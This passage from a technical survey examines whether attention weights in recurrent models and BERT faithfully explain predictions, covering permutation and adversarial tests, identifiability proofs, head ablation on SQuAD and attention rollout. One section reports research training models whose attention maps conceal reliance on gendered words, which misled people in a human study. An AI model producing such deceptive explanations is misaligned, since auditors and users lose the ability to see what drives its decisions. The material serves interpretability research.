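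Jain and Wallace next shuffled the attention weights randomly among the words 100 times, leaving the hidden states alone, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many film reviews the prediction barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on one word. But Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) later noted in *Attention is not not Explanation* that, in Jain and Wallace's plots, shuffling usually changed the predictions for CNN questions.

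Jain and Wallace then searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the original that give nearly the same output. For one alternative row $\alpha'$, the problem is

$$\max_{\alpha'} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y', \hat y) \le \epsilon$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. TVD is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.05 for question answering and 0.01 for classification. Every dataset had many examples where a quite different row of weights passed the test, even though the original row had a high weight.

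One of their bAbI examples is the story "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", with the question "Where is Sandra?" The adversarial weights changed the output by 0.003. In a CNN example about a minister who noticed a camera in a shop, the change was 0.005. Wiegreffe and Pinter observed that in both cases the adversarial weights had moved to another occurrence of the correct word. In the bAbI story, one "garden" is in John's sentence and the other is in Sandra's, so the original and adversarial weights suggest different reasons for the same answer.

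This matters for BERT because a SQuAD model picks a position in the passage, giving each "garden" its own start logit. If a change in attention moved the prediction from one "garden" to the other, BERT would return a different span, while the bAbI model's output would stay the same.

### Zeroing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention correctly ranks by importance the hidden states that enter the attention layer, which is less demanding than testing whether it identifies important words. They set some attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final layer.

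In one set of models, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document. In 8% to 12% of test documents, depending on the dataset, zeroing the highest weight flipped the model's decision but zeroing a random weight did not. The reverse was much rarer. In 84% to 90%, neither change flipped the decision, probably partly because several sentences carried the same information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

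They then set attention weights to zero, starting with the highest, until the decision flipped. If the highest weights explain the decision, zeroing a few of them should be enough. In models with a recurrent encoder that attended over hundreds of words, it often took a large fraction of the weights. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the number of documents where ranking by gradient flipped the decision sooner was at least 1.6 times the number where ranking by attention did. When the encoder could mix information only between neighbouring words, decisions flipped much earlier. With no encoder, ranking by attention generally did as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

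These results fit Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing, and BERT mixes information between words in every layer.

### The argument and the replies

Jain and Wallace's case against attention has three premises:

1. A faithful explanation should agree with other measures of what was important to the prediction.
2. It should be exclusive, so that a very different explanation does not fit the same prediction.
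3. Attention weights in recurrent models often fail both requirements.

Wiegreffe and Pinter hardly contested the results on the first requirement and called those experiments convincing. But the requirement itself is open to question. Jain and Wallace said that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that how strong the correlation "should" be is subjective. If attention and leave-one-out disagree about a word, either could be wrong, since leave-one-out can miss a word the model used when other words carry the same information.

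In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) compared attention with a different standard, the amount of information that hidden states contain about the model's output. They grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weight, so that the most attended state from every example was in one group, the second most attended in another, and so on, and estimated the information in each group. They tested bAbI as well as classification tasks. With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, where a small network computes the score, higher ranks tended to contain more information. This is a partial defence of attention, but it describes averages over a test set, and a hidden state can contain information that the final layer doesn't use. The results are also less encouraging for BERT, because its scaled dot-product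 attention did worse than additive attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter mostly criticized the requirement that an explanation be exclusive. They argued that attention is meant to provide *an* explanation, not necessarily *the* explanation. A film review with 179 words has 179 weights, which a binary classifier reduces to one number, so many sets of weights will give the same number. Finding another set does not show that the first is false or meaningless.

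They also objected to how Jain and Wallace obtained the alternative weights. A model's attention weights come from parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each example, so they never showed that a model could produce their alternatives consistently.

To see what a fair test would show, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models with uniform attention, which gives every hidden state equal weight. On news topics, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the attention weights on this task should do little damage. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies without an adversary. For patients without diabetes, the weights already differed so much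 between these models that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less remarkable.

Next they trained a complete adversarial model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model, $a$ is the adversary, and KL is another measure of the distance between two distributions. The loss rewards the adversary for matching the original predictions with different attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. One adversary trained on film reviews scored an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, while its attention weights differed by a JSD of 0.405, well over half the maximum. On short sentences from reviews, they could increase the distance almost as far as they liked without losing accuracy. The alternatives were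 usually less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, but they existed even on Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms, as the two authors acknowledged.

Finally, they tested whether the original weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and imposed weights from another source on it. These are its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
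|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights were a poor substitute except on the anemia data, where they were also closer to the original weights than in the other tasks.

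This doesn't settle whether the weights are faithful. Weights on generally informative words, such as "brilliant" in a review, help the simple network whether or not the LSTM relied on those words for its prediction. The adversarial LSTM may also have moved information from "brilliant" into the hidden state of a neighbouring word and attended to that state. Its weights would then match its own computation but be useless to a network that has access only to the neighbouring word itself.

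Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one possible. An alternative set of weights isn't an equally good explanation just because it exists, since the model didn't compute it. But a weaker version of Jain and Wallace's point still holds. If a completely different set of weights barely changes the output, the output did not depend much on the particular weights in the heat map.

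### Questions need attention more than reviews do

Wiegreffe and Pinter experimented only on binary classification and left question answering to future work. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that the choice of task explains much of the disagreement. In a review classifier, a word's attention score depends on its hidden state and fixed parameters. They regard the resulting weight as a gate that lets useful words through and holds others back. In question answering, the score also depends on the question, so the same word in the same passage can get a high weight for one question and a low weight for another.

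They overwrote the weights in both kinds of model. The table gives the original accuracy and the change in percentage points.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Uniform weights in training and testing | Uniform weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
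| bAbI, two facts | 95.8 | −47.4 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
| bAbI, three facts | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |

Shuffling the weights reduced accuracy on CNN to less than 9%, which is strong evidence against concluding from film reviews that attention weights are interchangeable.

But the size of the drop is partly due to the model's design. As Jain and Wallace define it, the final layer receives only the weighted sum of the passage's hidden states, so the question can influence the answer only through the attention weights. With uniform weights, the model has to answer without access to the question, so we would expect accuracy to collapse. The experiment shows that the weights are necessary, but it can't show that the most highly weighted word is the reason for the answer. It also doesn't contradict the adversarial result, because nearly all random shuffles move the weight to wrong words, while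 the adversarial search could find another mention of the right one.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. On bAbI with the original weights, the prediction was correct and the words were relevant in 97% of cases. Shuffling the weights left only 24% of the bAbI predictions correct, compared with 84% for film reviews. The bAbI maps are therefore plausible, and the model depends on them. But a story with a 40-word vocabulary is an easy case, because a model that answers correctly has few other words it could weight highly.

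### Training a model to hide what it uses

Jain and Wallace changed the weights after training. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, changed the training itself, so the misleading weights are ones that the model really computes. They chose some "impermissible" words, such as "he" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

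Here $m$ is the total attention on impermissible words. The penalty is zero when $m$ is 0 and grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1. The model can reduce the penalty by no longer using the words, or by using them in a way that doesn't show up in the weights.

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data selected so that gender was a useful clue. A recurrent model was 96.4% accurate and put 50.3% of its attention on gendered words. When trained with the penalty, it put 0.08% of its attention on them, with the same accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 93% when the gendered words were removed, so the penalized model was almost certainly still using them. In a human study, people who saw the manipulated attention maps believed that such models did not rely on gender.

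The method worked less well on a sentiment task with an irrelevant sentence added to each review. The recurrent model's attention on the review fell from 77.7% to 0.04%, but its accuracy also fell, from 76.9% to 60.6%.

Pruthi and colleagues also applied their method to BERT-base, on classification tasks where the output depends on [CLS]. In BERT, information from an impermissible word could reach a permitted word in an early layer and then [CLS] in a later one. To prevent this, they blocked attention between permitted and impermissible words in every layer. They let [CLS] attend to every token but stopped other tokens from attending to [CLS]. They then penalised the attention from [CLS] to impermissible words, using either the average over heads or the head with the most such attention. The second version is meant for a suspicious reader who inspects each head.

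Models got around the penalty in several ways. Recurrent models moved information to neighbouring words. Where that was impossible, models tended to lengthen the vectors of impermissible words. If a weight falls from 0.5 to 0.005 and the vector becomes 100 times as long, the contribution to the sum is unchanged. The norm-based measure of Kobayashi and colleagues could expose the second method, but not the first.

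This experiment should worry an auditor who receives a model from someone with a reason to hide something. It is less relevant to an ordinary BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, because nobody has penalised attention to particular words. Pruthi and colleagues similarly write that any insight from attention would depend on knowing the training objective.

### What carries over to BERT

The worry about mixing is the one that applies most directly to BERT. Jain and Wallace's recurrent models had one encoder that mixed information between words before a single attention layer, while in BERT-base eleven layers mix it before the last layer.

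Attention is also indispensable for question answering in BERT, for a similar reason. Attention is the only operation in BERT that moves information between tokens, so a passage token can receive information about the question only through it. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in a growing number of BERT's layers and found that performance fell substantially, even on single-text classification, where shuffling had barely affected their recurrent models. They attributed this to BERT computing each weight relative to another token, which means the weights are not simple gates. However, their BERT models made predictions from [CLS] and did not select spans.

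The experiments on single weights are harder to transfer to BERT. Information can reach the start logit by many routes through its 144 attention matrices and residual connections, so overwriting one row may do nothing because another route compensates. Zeroing a weight and rescaling the rest, as Serrano and Smith did, would also be risky in a head with most of its weight on [SEP], because removing that weight would inflate all the others. They warned that decision flips are too crude a measure for tasks with many possible outputs. In SQuAD, a change from "within a cloud" to "a cloud" would count as a flip, so the change in the start and end logits would be more informative.

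### Different weights with exactly the same output

One argument against the uniqueness of attention weights does apply to BERT. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that, for long enough inputs, infinitely many attention rows give exactly the same head output. This follows from the sizes of the matrices, whereas Jain and Wallace had to search for weights that gave nearly the same output.

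Take the row for "within" in one head, with 384 tokens in the input. Call the row $a$ and the matrix of value vectors $V$. $V$ has 384 rows and 64 columns, and the head's output for "within" is $aV$. Now add a change $\tilde a$ to the row. The new row is a valid set of attention weights with the same output if

$$\tilde a V = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \tilde a_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

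The unknowns are the 384 entries of $\tilde a$. The first condition consists of 64 linear equations, one for each column of $V$, and the second adds one more. Each equation removes at most one direction of change, so at least 384 − 65 = 319 directions remain. The third condition limits how far the row can move. A softmax never produces zero, so every entry of $a$ is positive, and a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. Such a step leaves the head's output unchanged, so all later hidden states and both logits also stay the same.

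Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have the scalar values 1, 2 and 3 and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the output is 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. Adding a multiple of (−1, 2, −1) to the weights changes neither their sum, since −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, nor the output, since −1 + 4 − 3 = 0. With the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the output is therefore still 2, although the middle token now has the highest weight instead of the lowest.

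Only real tokens count, because BERT masks padding, so a question and passage with 150 real tokens have at least 85 such directions. The guarantee begins at 66 tokens, so it doesn't cover the 26-token Captum example, where the weights are unique as long as the value vectors are linearly independent. The proof also doesn't show how different the alternatives are. If a row has 0.95 on [SEP] and tiny weights elsewhere, a change that lowers one of the tiny weights soon brings it to zero and can go no further, so the alternative may look much the same on a heat map.

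Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting a row into two perpendicular components, one that contributes nothing to the head's output and one that produces all of it. They remove the first and call the second effective attention. In the three-token case, effective attention is the multiple of (1, 2, 3) that gives an output of 2, which is about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). Both (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) have this effective attention.

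They computed effective attention for pre-trained BERT-base on the Wikipedia text that Clark and colleagues had used. Raw and effective attention were identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation declined as inputs got longer. The peak at [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention. This supports the no-op account of attention to [SEP].

Effective attention is harder to interpret than raw attention because its weights are no longer proportions of a whole. In the example they add up to 0.86, and with other values some would be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects to this and proposes "efficient" attention weights, which are also unique but still form a probability distribution. Effective attention, like raw attention, is the same for both logits. It removes only what is irrelevant to the head's immediate output, so it keeps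 anything that only later layers discard.

### Whether BERT could produce the alternatives

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the argument. Brunner and colleagues treat the weights as freely chosen numbers, but a head computes them from queries and keys. Each query and key has 64 numbers, so the matrix of scores before the softmax has a rank of at most 64, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most 64 of them. The head can produce an alternative attention matrix only if some score matrix within this limit gives that matrix after the softmax.

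To see how much this matters, they trained a one-layer Transformer on film reviews. They then took a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens and used the method of Brunner and colleagues to construct 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each. All of these matrices required a score matrix of full rank, above the limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

That doesn't make the weights unique, because although randomly constructed matrices almost always have full rank, other matrices could fall within the limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but still prone to non-uniqueness.

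A rough count for BERT leads to the same conclusion. If only the query of "within" can change, while the keys and values stay fixed, there are 64 numbers to vary. Keeping the head's output fixed imposes 64 conditions, so in general the query cannot change gradually without changing the output. If all the queries and keys can change, there are 2 × 384 × 64 = 49,152 numbers to vary, and keeping the output fixed for every token imposes 24,576 conditions. About 4,000 of the remaining directions change the queries and keys without changing the weights. In the other 20,000 or so, the attention matrix can change while the head's output stays the same.

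A head of BERT's size could produce alternative maps for a given passage, but it would need different keys, which require different parameters or different hidden states from the layers below. Different parameters would also affect every other passage, and the proof does not guarantee that the model would still answer questions about those passages correctly. This is Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection again, and it applies to BERT as much as to an LSTM. To show that a SQuAD model could have given the same answers with different attention, someone would have to train such a model.

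## Removing attention heads from a SQuAD model

Overwriting one row of attention weights in BERT may leave the answer unchanged, because the same information can still reach the output through other heads. Removing whole groups of heads blocks many of those paths at once. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) did this to a model fine-tuned on SQuAD. They grouped the heads by the kind of attention map each one produces, so the experiment also tests whether the model needs the diagonals and stripes seen in these maps.

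### Four types of head

The model was BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, 384 in total. Guan and colleagues ran 1,000 SQuAD examples through it and reduced each head to 21 averages. These are the shares of attention that a token gives to itself, to each of four very common tokens ([CLS], [SEP], the comma and the full stop), and to other tokens in each of 16 bands of distance. In a 160-token input, each band is ten tokens wide, so the first covers roughly the ten nearest tokens on either side.

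Guan and colleagues then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group heads with similar averages into four clusters. Kovaleva and colleagues had needed hand-labelled maps to sort heads. The clustering still required some human judgement, since three or five clusters were also stable, and Guan and colleagues chose four partly because people could interpret them. When they repeated the clustering ten times on random halves of the data, about 96% of the assignments stayed the same.

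Removing a head meant setting all its attention weights to zero, so it added nothing to any token's hidden state. Making a head uniform meant giving every token the same weight, 1/L for an input of L tokens. The model was not retrained after either change. The intact model's accuracy on the SQuAD 1.1 development set was 82.85.

| Type | Where most attention goes | Heads | Main layers | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy with uniform weights |
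|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Distant tokens | 100 | Early | 79.92 | 74.68 |
| Diagonal | Nearby tokens | 102 | Nearly all | 4.59 | 1.27 |
| Dense-and-vertical | Distant tokens and special tokens | 131 | Middle | 73.33 | 9.13 |
| Vertical | Special tokens and punctuation | 51 | Late | 81.42 | 53.17 |

(The head counts follow from the published percentages, if the 25.56% printed for diagonal heads is a misprint for 26.56%. As printed, the four percentages add up to only 98.99%.)

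The model can answer almost nothing without its diagonal heads. Yet these heads mostly link words to their neighbours, so their maps would be useless for explaining why the answer is "within a cloud" and not "ice crystals". The vertical heads produce the most visible stripes in a heat map, but the model loses only 1.43 points without them. A pattern's visibility is therefore a poor guide to how much the model needs it. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, it isn't true that most of the heads doing the "heavy lifting" are even potentially interpretable.

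### Why uniform weights do more harm than removal

The results for the vertical heads look contradictory. Removing these heads barely lowers the model's score, but keeping them and spreading their attention evenly lowers it by almost 30 points.

The likely explanation is that vertical heads normally add very little, and uniform weights make them add something that hurts performance. Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to [SEP] is a no-op, and the vector lengths measured by Kobayashi and colleagues support this. If so, removing a vertical head changes little. Uniform weights, however, move nearly all the head's attention from [SEP] to ordinary words, whose vectors are longer.

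Suppose a head puts 0.95 of a token's attention on [SEP], whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.05 on a word whose vector has length 2. Its output has a length of at most 0.095 + 0.1, or about 0.2. With uniform weights over 150 tokens, the output is the average of 150 vectors, most of which have a length of about 2. The average would also have a length of about 2, ten times the earlier output, if the vectors all pointed the same way, but only about 2/√150, or 0.16, if they pointed in random directions and mostly canceled. So the explanation only works if the vectors of ordinary words tend to point in a similar direction. They probably do to some extent, because a head adds the same bias term to every value vector.

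A uniform head also adds the same vector to every token, because all its rows are identical. If no further computation followed, this would shift all the start logits equally and not change the answer. The damage must therefore come from later steps, which receive hidden states unlike those in training.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. "Deletion" takes away information the model was using, and "spoofing" inserts information that misleads or confuses later steps. Removing the vertical heads loses 1.43 points and already deletes everything they supplied, so the further 28.25 points lost with uniform weights must come from what those weights inserted.

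The same reasoning undermines two conclusions that Guan and colleagues drew. They called the attention values of dense heads trivial because replacing them with uniform weights lowered the score by less than 10 points. But if uniform weights were a fair approximation to what these heads do, they should do less harm than removing the heads. Uniform weights lowered the score by 8.17 points, and removal lowered it by only 2.93. Guan and colleagues also took the collapse to 9.13 as a sign that dense-and-vertical heads are crucial, although the model scores 73.33 without any of them.

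The claim that vertical heads normally add little is less certain, and another result from the same experiment makes it look doubtful. With the dense-and-vertical heads already gone, removing the vertical heads as well lowered accuracy from 73.33 to 56.87, a loss of 16.46 points. If the vertical heads' outputs were always close to zero, removing them should hardly matter, whether or not the dense-and-vertical heads were present. The vertical heads may carry some information that the dense-and-vertical heads normally supply too. Or a damaged model may be so close to error on many questions that even a tiny change makes its answer wrong.

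Several experiments could test this. The simplest is to measure the lengths of the vertical heads' outputs in the SQuAD model, since Kobayashi and colleagues measured them in a pre-trained BERT-base. Another is to keep each row's original weight on special tokens and punctuation and spread only the rest evenly. If unwanted content from ordinary words caused the loss of accuracy, accuracy should then stay close to the baseline. One could also shrink each uniform head's output to its original length, to see whether the size of the inserted vector caused the loss.

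There is a precedent for a milder substitution. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the attention matrices of selected heads with constant ones. To choose the heads, it gave each head $h$ a mixture

$$B^h = \lambda^h A^h + (1-\lambda^h)\, C^h$$

where $A^h$ is the head's real attention matrix, $C^h$ is the constant one, and $\lambda^h$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. A small $\lambda^h$ suggests that the head has little need to adapt its attention to the input. In SQuAD the position of the first [SEP] depends on the length of the question, so a matrix with fixed positions would often miss it. Fixed shares for each of the 21 categories of Guan and colleagues would work better, and would preserve the stripes.

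### Attention within and between sentences

Guan and colleagues also deleted parts of attention matrices, either the attention between tokens in the same sentence or the attention between tokens in different sentences. They did this for one type of head or for all types except one. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Type | Loses attention within sentences | Loses attention between sentences | Is the only type with attention within sentences | Is the only type with attention between sentences |
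|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 16.96 | 82.29 | 71.80 | 10.11 |
| Dense-and-vertical | 80.28 | 77.95 | 14.83 | 75.54 |

The model needs attention within sentences almost only in the diagonal heads. Removing it from those heads makes accuracy collapse, while removing it from all the other heads leaves accuracy above 70. The model hardly needs the diagonal heads' attention between sentences.

Attention between sentences is more relevant to explaining an answer, because it includes attention that carries information from the question to the passage. When only the 131 dense-and-vertical heads keep this attention, the model scores 75.54. Guan and colleagues conclude that these heads are responsible for global information. But the model scores slightly higher, at 77.95, when only the other 253 heads keep it. So either set can pass enough information between sentences to answer most questions.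 We can't tell from this experiment which set the intact model used for a given answer.

The low scores are harder to interpret because Guan and colleagues don't report whether they rescaled the remaining weights after deleting part of a matrix. If they did, a diagonal head that lost its neighbours would have put all its attention on other sentences, and the unwanted content from those sentences would have caused some of the fall to 16.96.

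### How many heads a question-answering model can lose

Removing heads by type is a crude way of finding the ones a model can spare. McCarley, Chakravarti and Sil (2019), in *Structured Pruning of BERT-based Question Answering Models*, let the training data choose. They wanted faster models, so they multiplied each head by a gate between 0 and 1, where 0 switches the head off. They then trained the gates for up to one pass through the data, with the rest of BERT frozen, to minimise

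$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{number of open gates}]$$

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers. The second adds a penalty for each remaining head, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more heads.

On SQuAD 2.0, this method removed 48% of the heads of a BERT-base model and lowered F1 by less than 5 points from a baseline of 75.0. When McCarley and colleagues removed heads at random, F1 fell abruptly as they removed more. The method also removed 44.3% of the heads of a BERT-large model, which lowered F1 from 84.6 to 84.2 without any retraining.

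That removes about 170 heads with a loss of 0.4 points. When Guan and colleagues removed the 151 dense and vertical heads, F1 fell by 5.6 points, and removing the 182 vertical and dense-and-vertical heads lowered it by 22. The comparison is rough because the models and the versions of SQuAD differ. But it suggests that each of the four types contains some heads that are necessary for the model's performance and others that are not, so a head's type is a weak basis for judging its individual map. The two studies agree better about layers. The gates left more heads in the middle layers than near the input or the answer, and most of the dense-and-vertical heads are also in the middle layers.

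The best-known figure for redundancy comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They removed 40% of the heads of a BERT-base model with no noticeable loss, after which accuracy dropped sharply. They could also reduce any single layer to its best head without a statistically significant change. But this model did natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, and not question answering. (A 2026 review, Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credits Michel and colleagues with removing 70% to 90% of BERT's heads, which is much more than they reported.)

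Removing heads may hurt question answering more than inference. An inference model makes one decision about the whole input, whereas a SQuAD model needs usable start and end logits for every token. McCarley and colleagues suspect that question-answering models are hard to compress for this reason and because they need long-range attention between question and passage. A translation model that Michel and colleagues tested supports the second reason. Most of its layers could be reduced to one head without much loss, but keeping only the best head in the last layer of attention from the translation to the source text lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by over 13 points from a baseline of 36.

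Some heads even hurt performance. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled attention in certain heads of BERT models for other language tasks, scores rose by up to 3.2 points.

### From lost accuracy to a reason for an answer

These results don't show that a map from a diagonal head is an important explanation or that one from a vertical head can be ignored, partly because heads can be redundant. Michel and colleagues called a removable head redundant only "given the rest of the model", and here the effect of removing one group depends heavily on whether the other remains. Removing the vertical heads alone lowers the score by 1.43 points and removing the dense-and-vertical heads alone lowers it by 9.52, a total of 10.95, but removing both lowers it by 25.98. As with the feature groups in the SQuAD baseline, a small separate loss therefore doesn't show that a head is unused. Kadem and Zheng also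 describe backup heads, which become active only when an experimenter disables others, so a model can look more redundant than it is in normal use.

Differences in the number of heads of each type also distort the comparison. Guan and colleagues call the vertical type insignificant, but it has only 51 heads. Removing vertical heads lowers the score by about 0.028 points per head, compared with about 0.029 for dense heads. A proper control would repeatedly remove 51 random heads from the same layers and count how often the loss is as small as the 1.43 points lost by removing the vertical heads. Guan and colleagues report no random removals. Such small losses might be quite common, since *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of ways to shrink networks, cites a finding that even random removal of BERT's parts works well as long as it doesn't remove much. Guan and colleagues also tested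 only one fine-tuned model, whereas *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) repeated its pruning with different random seeds and counted how often each head was kept.

The number of heads removed can't explain the result for diagonal heads, though. There are about as many dense heads as diagonal ones, but removing the dense heads lowered the score by 2.93 points, compared with 78.26 for the diagonal heads.

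A more serious worry about the diagonal heads is that removing them may itself have disrupted the later layers. Removing a head means replacing its output with zero, a value the head may never produce. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers into unfamiliar states. Li and Janson tried to measure how much of the damage comes from this effect. They used gradient descent to find the constant replacement for each component that did the least harm, then compared the resulting loss with the loss from zeroing.

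They tested GPT-2 small, a text-generating model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero. They argue that the other 88.9% of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. The ratio could be very different for a large group of heads in BERT, but part of the 78-point loss may come from spoofing rather than from losing information the diagonal heads supply.

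Researchers have since become more careful about this. Kadem and Zheng describe mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset, as a partial remedy, because the average is usually less strange to later layers than zero. It isn't a complete one. In Li and Janson's test, the best constant still did only a third as much damage as the mean. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) removed components by zeroing and then repeated its main experiments with mean ablation, to check that its findings didn't depend on the method. Repeating the experiment of Guan and colleagues in this way would be cheap, and would show whether diagonal heads are really so much more important than the others. (Similar interventions now help researchers select heads in large language models.)

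Even a perfect ablation would leave a gap between the dataset and the single answer. A net loss of 1.43 points could mean that 1.43% of answers went wrong, or that 5% went wrong and 3.57% were put right. The published scores contain a sign of such mixed effects. When the diagonal heads lost their attention between sentences, accuracy fell from 82.85 to 82.29 while F1 rose from 89.68 to 89.91, so some answers must have improved as others got worse. Michel and colleagues allowed for this when they ranked heads for removal. Their importance score for head $h$ is

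$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

where $\xi_h$ is a switch that is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$. They found the absolute value crucial, because without it, examples that a head helps would cancel out examples that it harms.

To explain why a model answered "within a cloud", one would have to remove the head while the model processes that question and record the change in the start logit of "within" and the end logit of "cloud". A large drop in the start logit would show that the head mattered to this answer. But for an input of 384 tokens, the head has 147,456 attention weights, and removing them all together can't show that the one large weight between "Where" and "cloud" caused the drop. Kadem and Zheng also note that ablation mostly tests whether a head is necessary, not whether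 it is sufficient, and that one head may have several functions.

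## Deletion tests of importance scores built from attention

People who look at an attention map usually want to know which words led to the answer, whereas removing a head shows how much the model needs that head. To test whether attention identifies those words, we first combine the 144 attention matrices into one score per token, called an attention-derived score. We then delete the tokens with high scores and measure how much the prediction changes.

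### From 144 matrices to one score per token

The simplest way to build an importance score is to average the attention matrices of the last layer's 12 heads and take one row. For a classifier this is the [CLS] row, because a BERT classifier predicts from the final hidden state of [CLS]. In a SQuAD model, that row would explain only the no-answer score. To explain why the answer starts at "within", we need the row for "within", and to explain why it ends at "cloud", we need the row for "cloud".

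A single row of the last layer describes only the last of 12 rounds of mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both average the heads in each layer to get a matrix $W$, and then allow for the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix $I$, in which every token attends only to itself:

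$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout treats each entry of $A$ as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It multiplies the proportions along each path from a token in the last layer to an input token, then adds up the products for all the paths. This is the same as multiplying the matrices of all the layers.

Take an invented network with two layers and two tokens, "within" and "cloud", in that order:

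$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing in the identity matrix and multiplying gives

$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.585&0.415\\0.375&0.625\end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer, the attention weight from "within" to the position of "cloud" is only 0.1. But rollout gives "cloud" a score of 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.415, because the first layer had already mixed a lot of information from "cloud" into the representation of "within".

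Attention flow treats the entries of $A$ as the capacities of pipes, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. From "within" in the last layer, the two paths to the input word "cloud" carry 0.4 and 0.05, for a score of 0.45. The score of "within" is 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. In deeper networks the paths share pipes, so we can't add up what each path could carry alone. We have to find the maximum flow, which takes time that grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

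Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer Transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word with an unknown-word symbol and compared the change in the probability of the correct class with the word's score. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, which fits the concern about later layers mixing information from different words, since each vector in the first layer still represents a single word.

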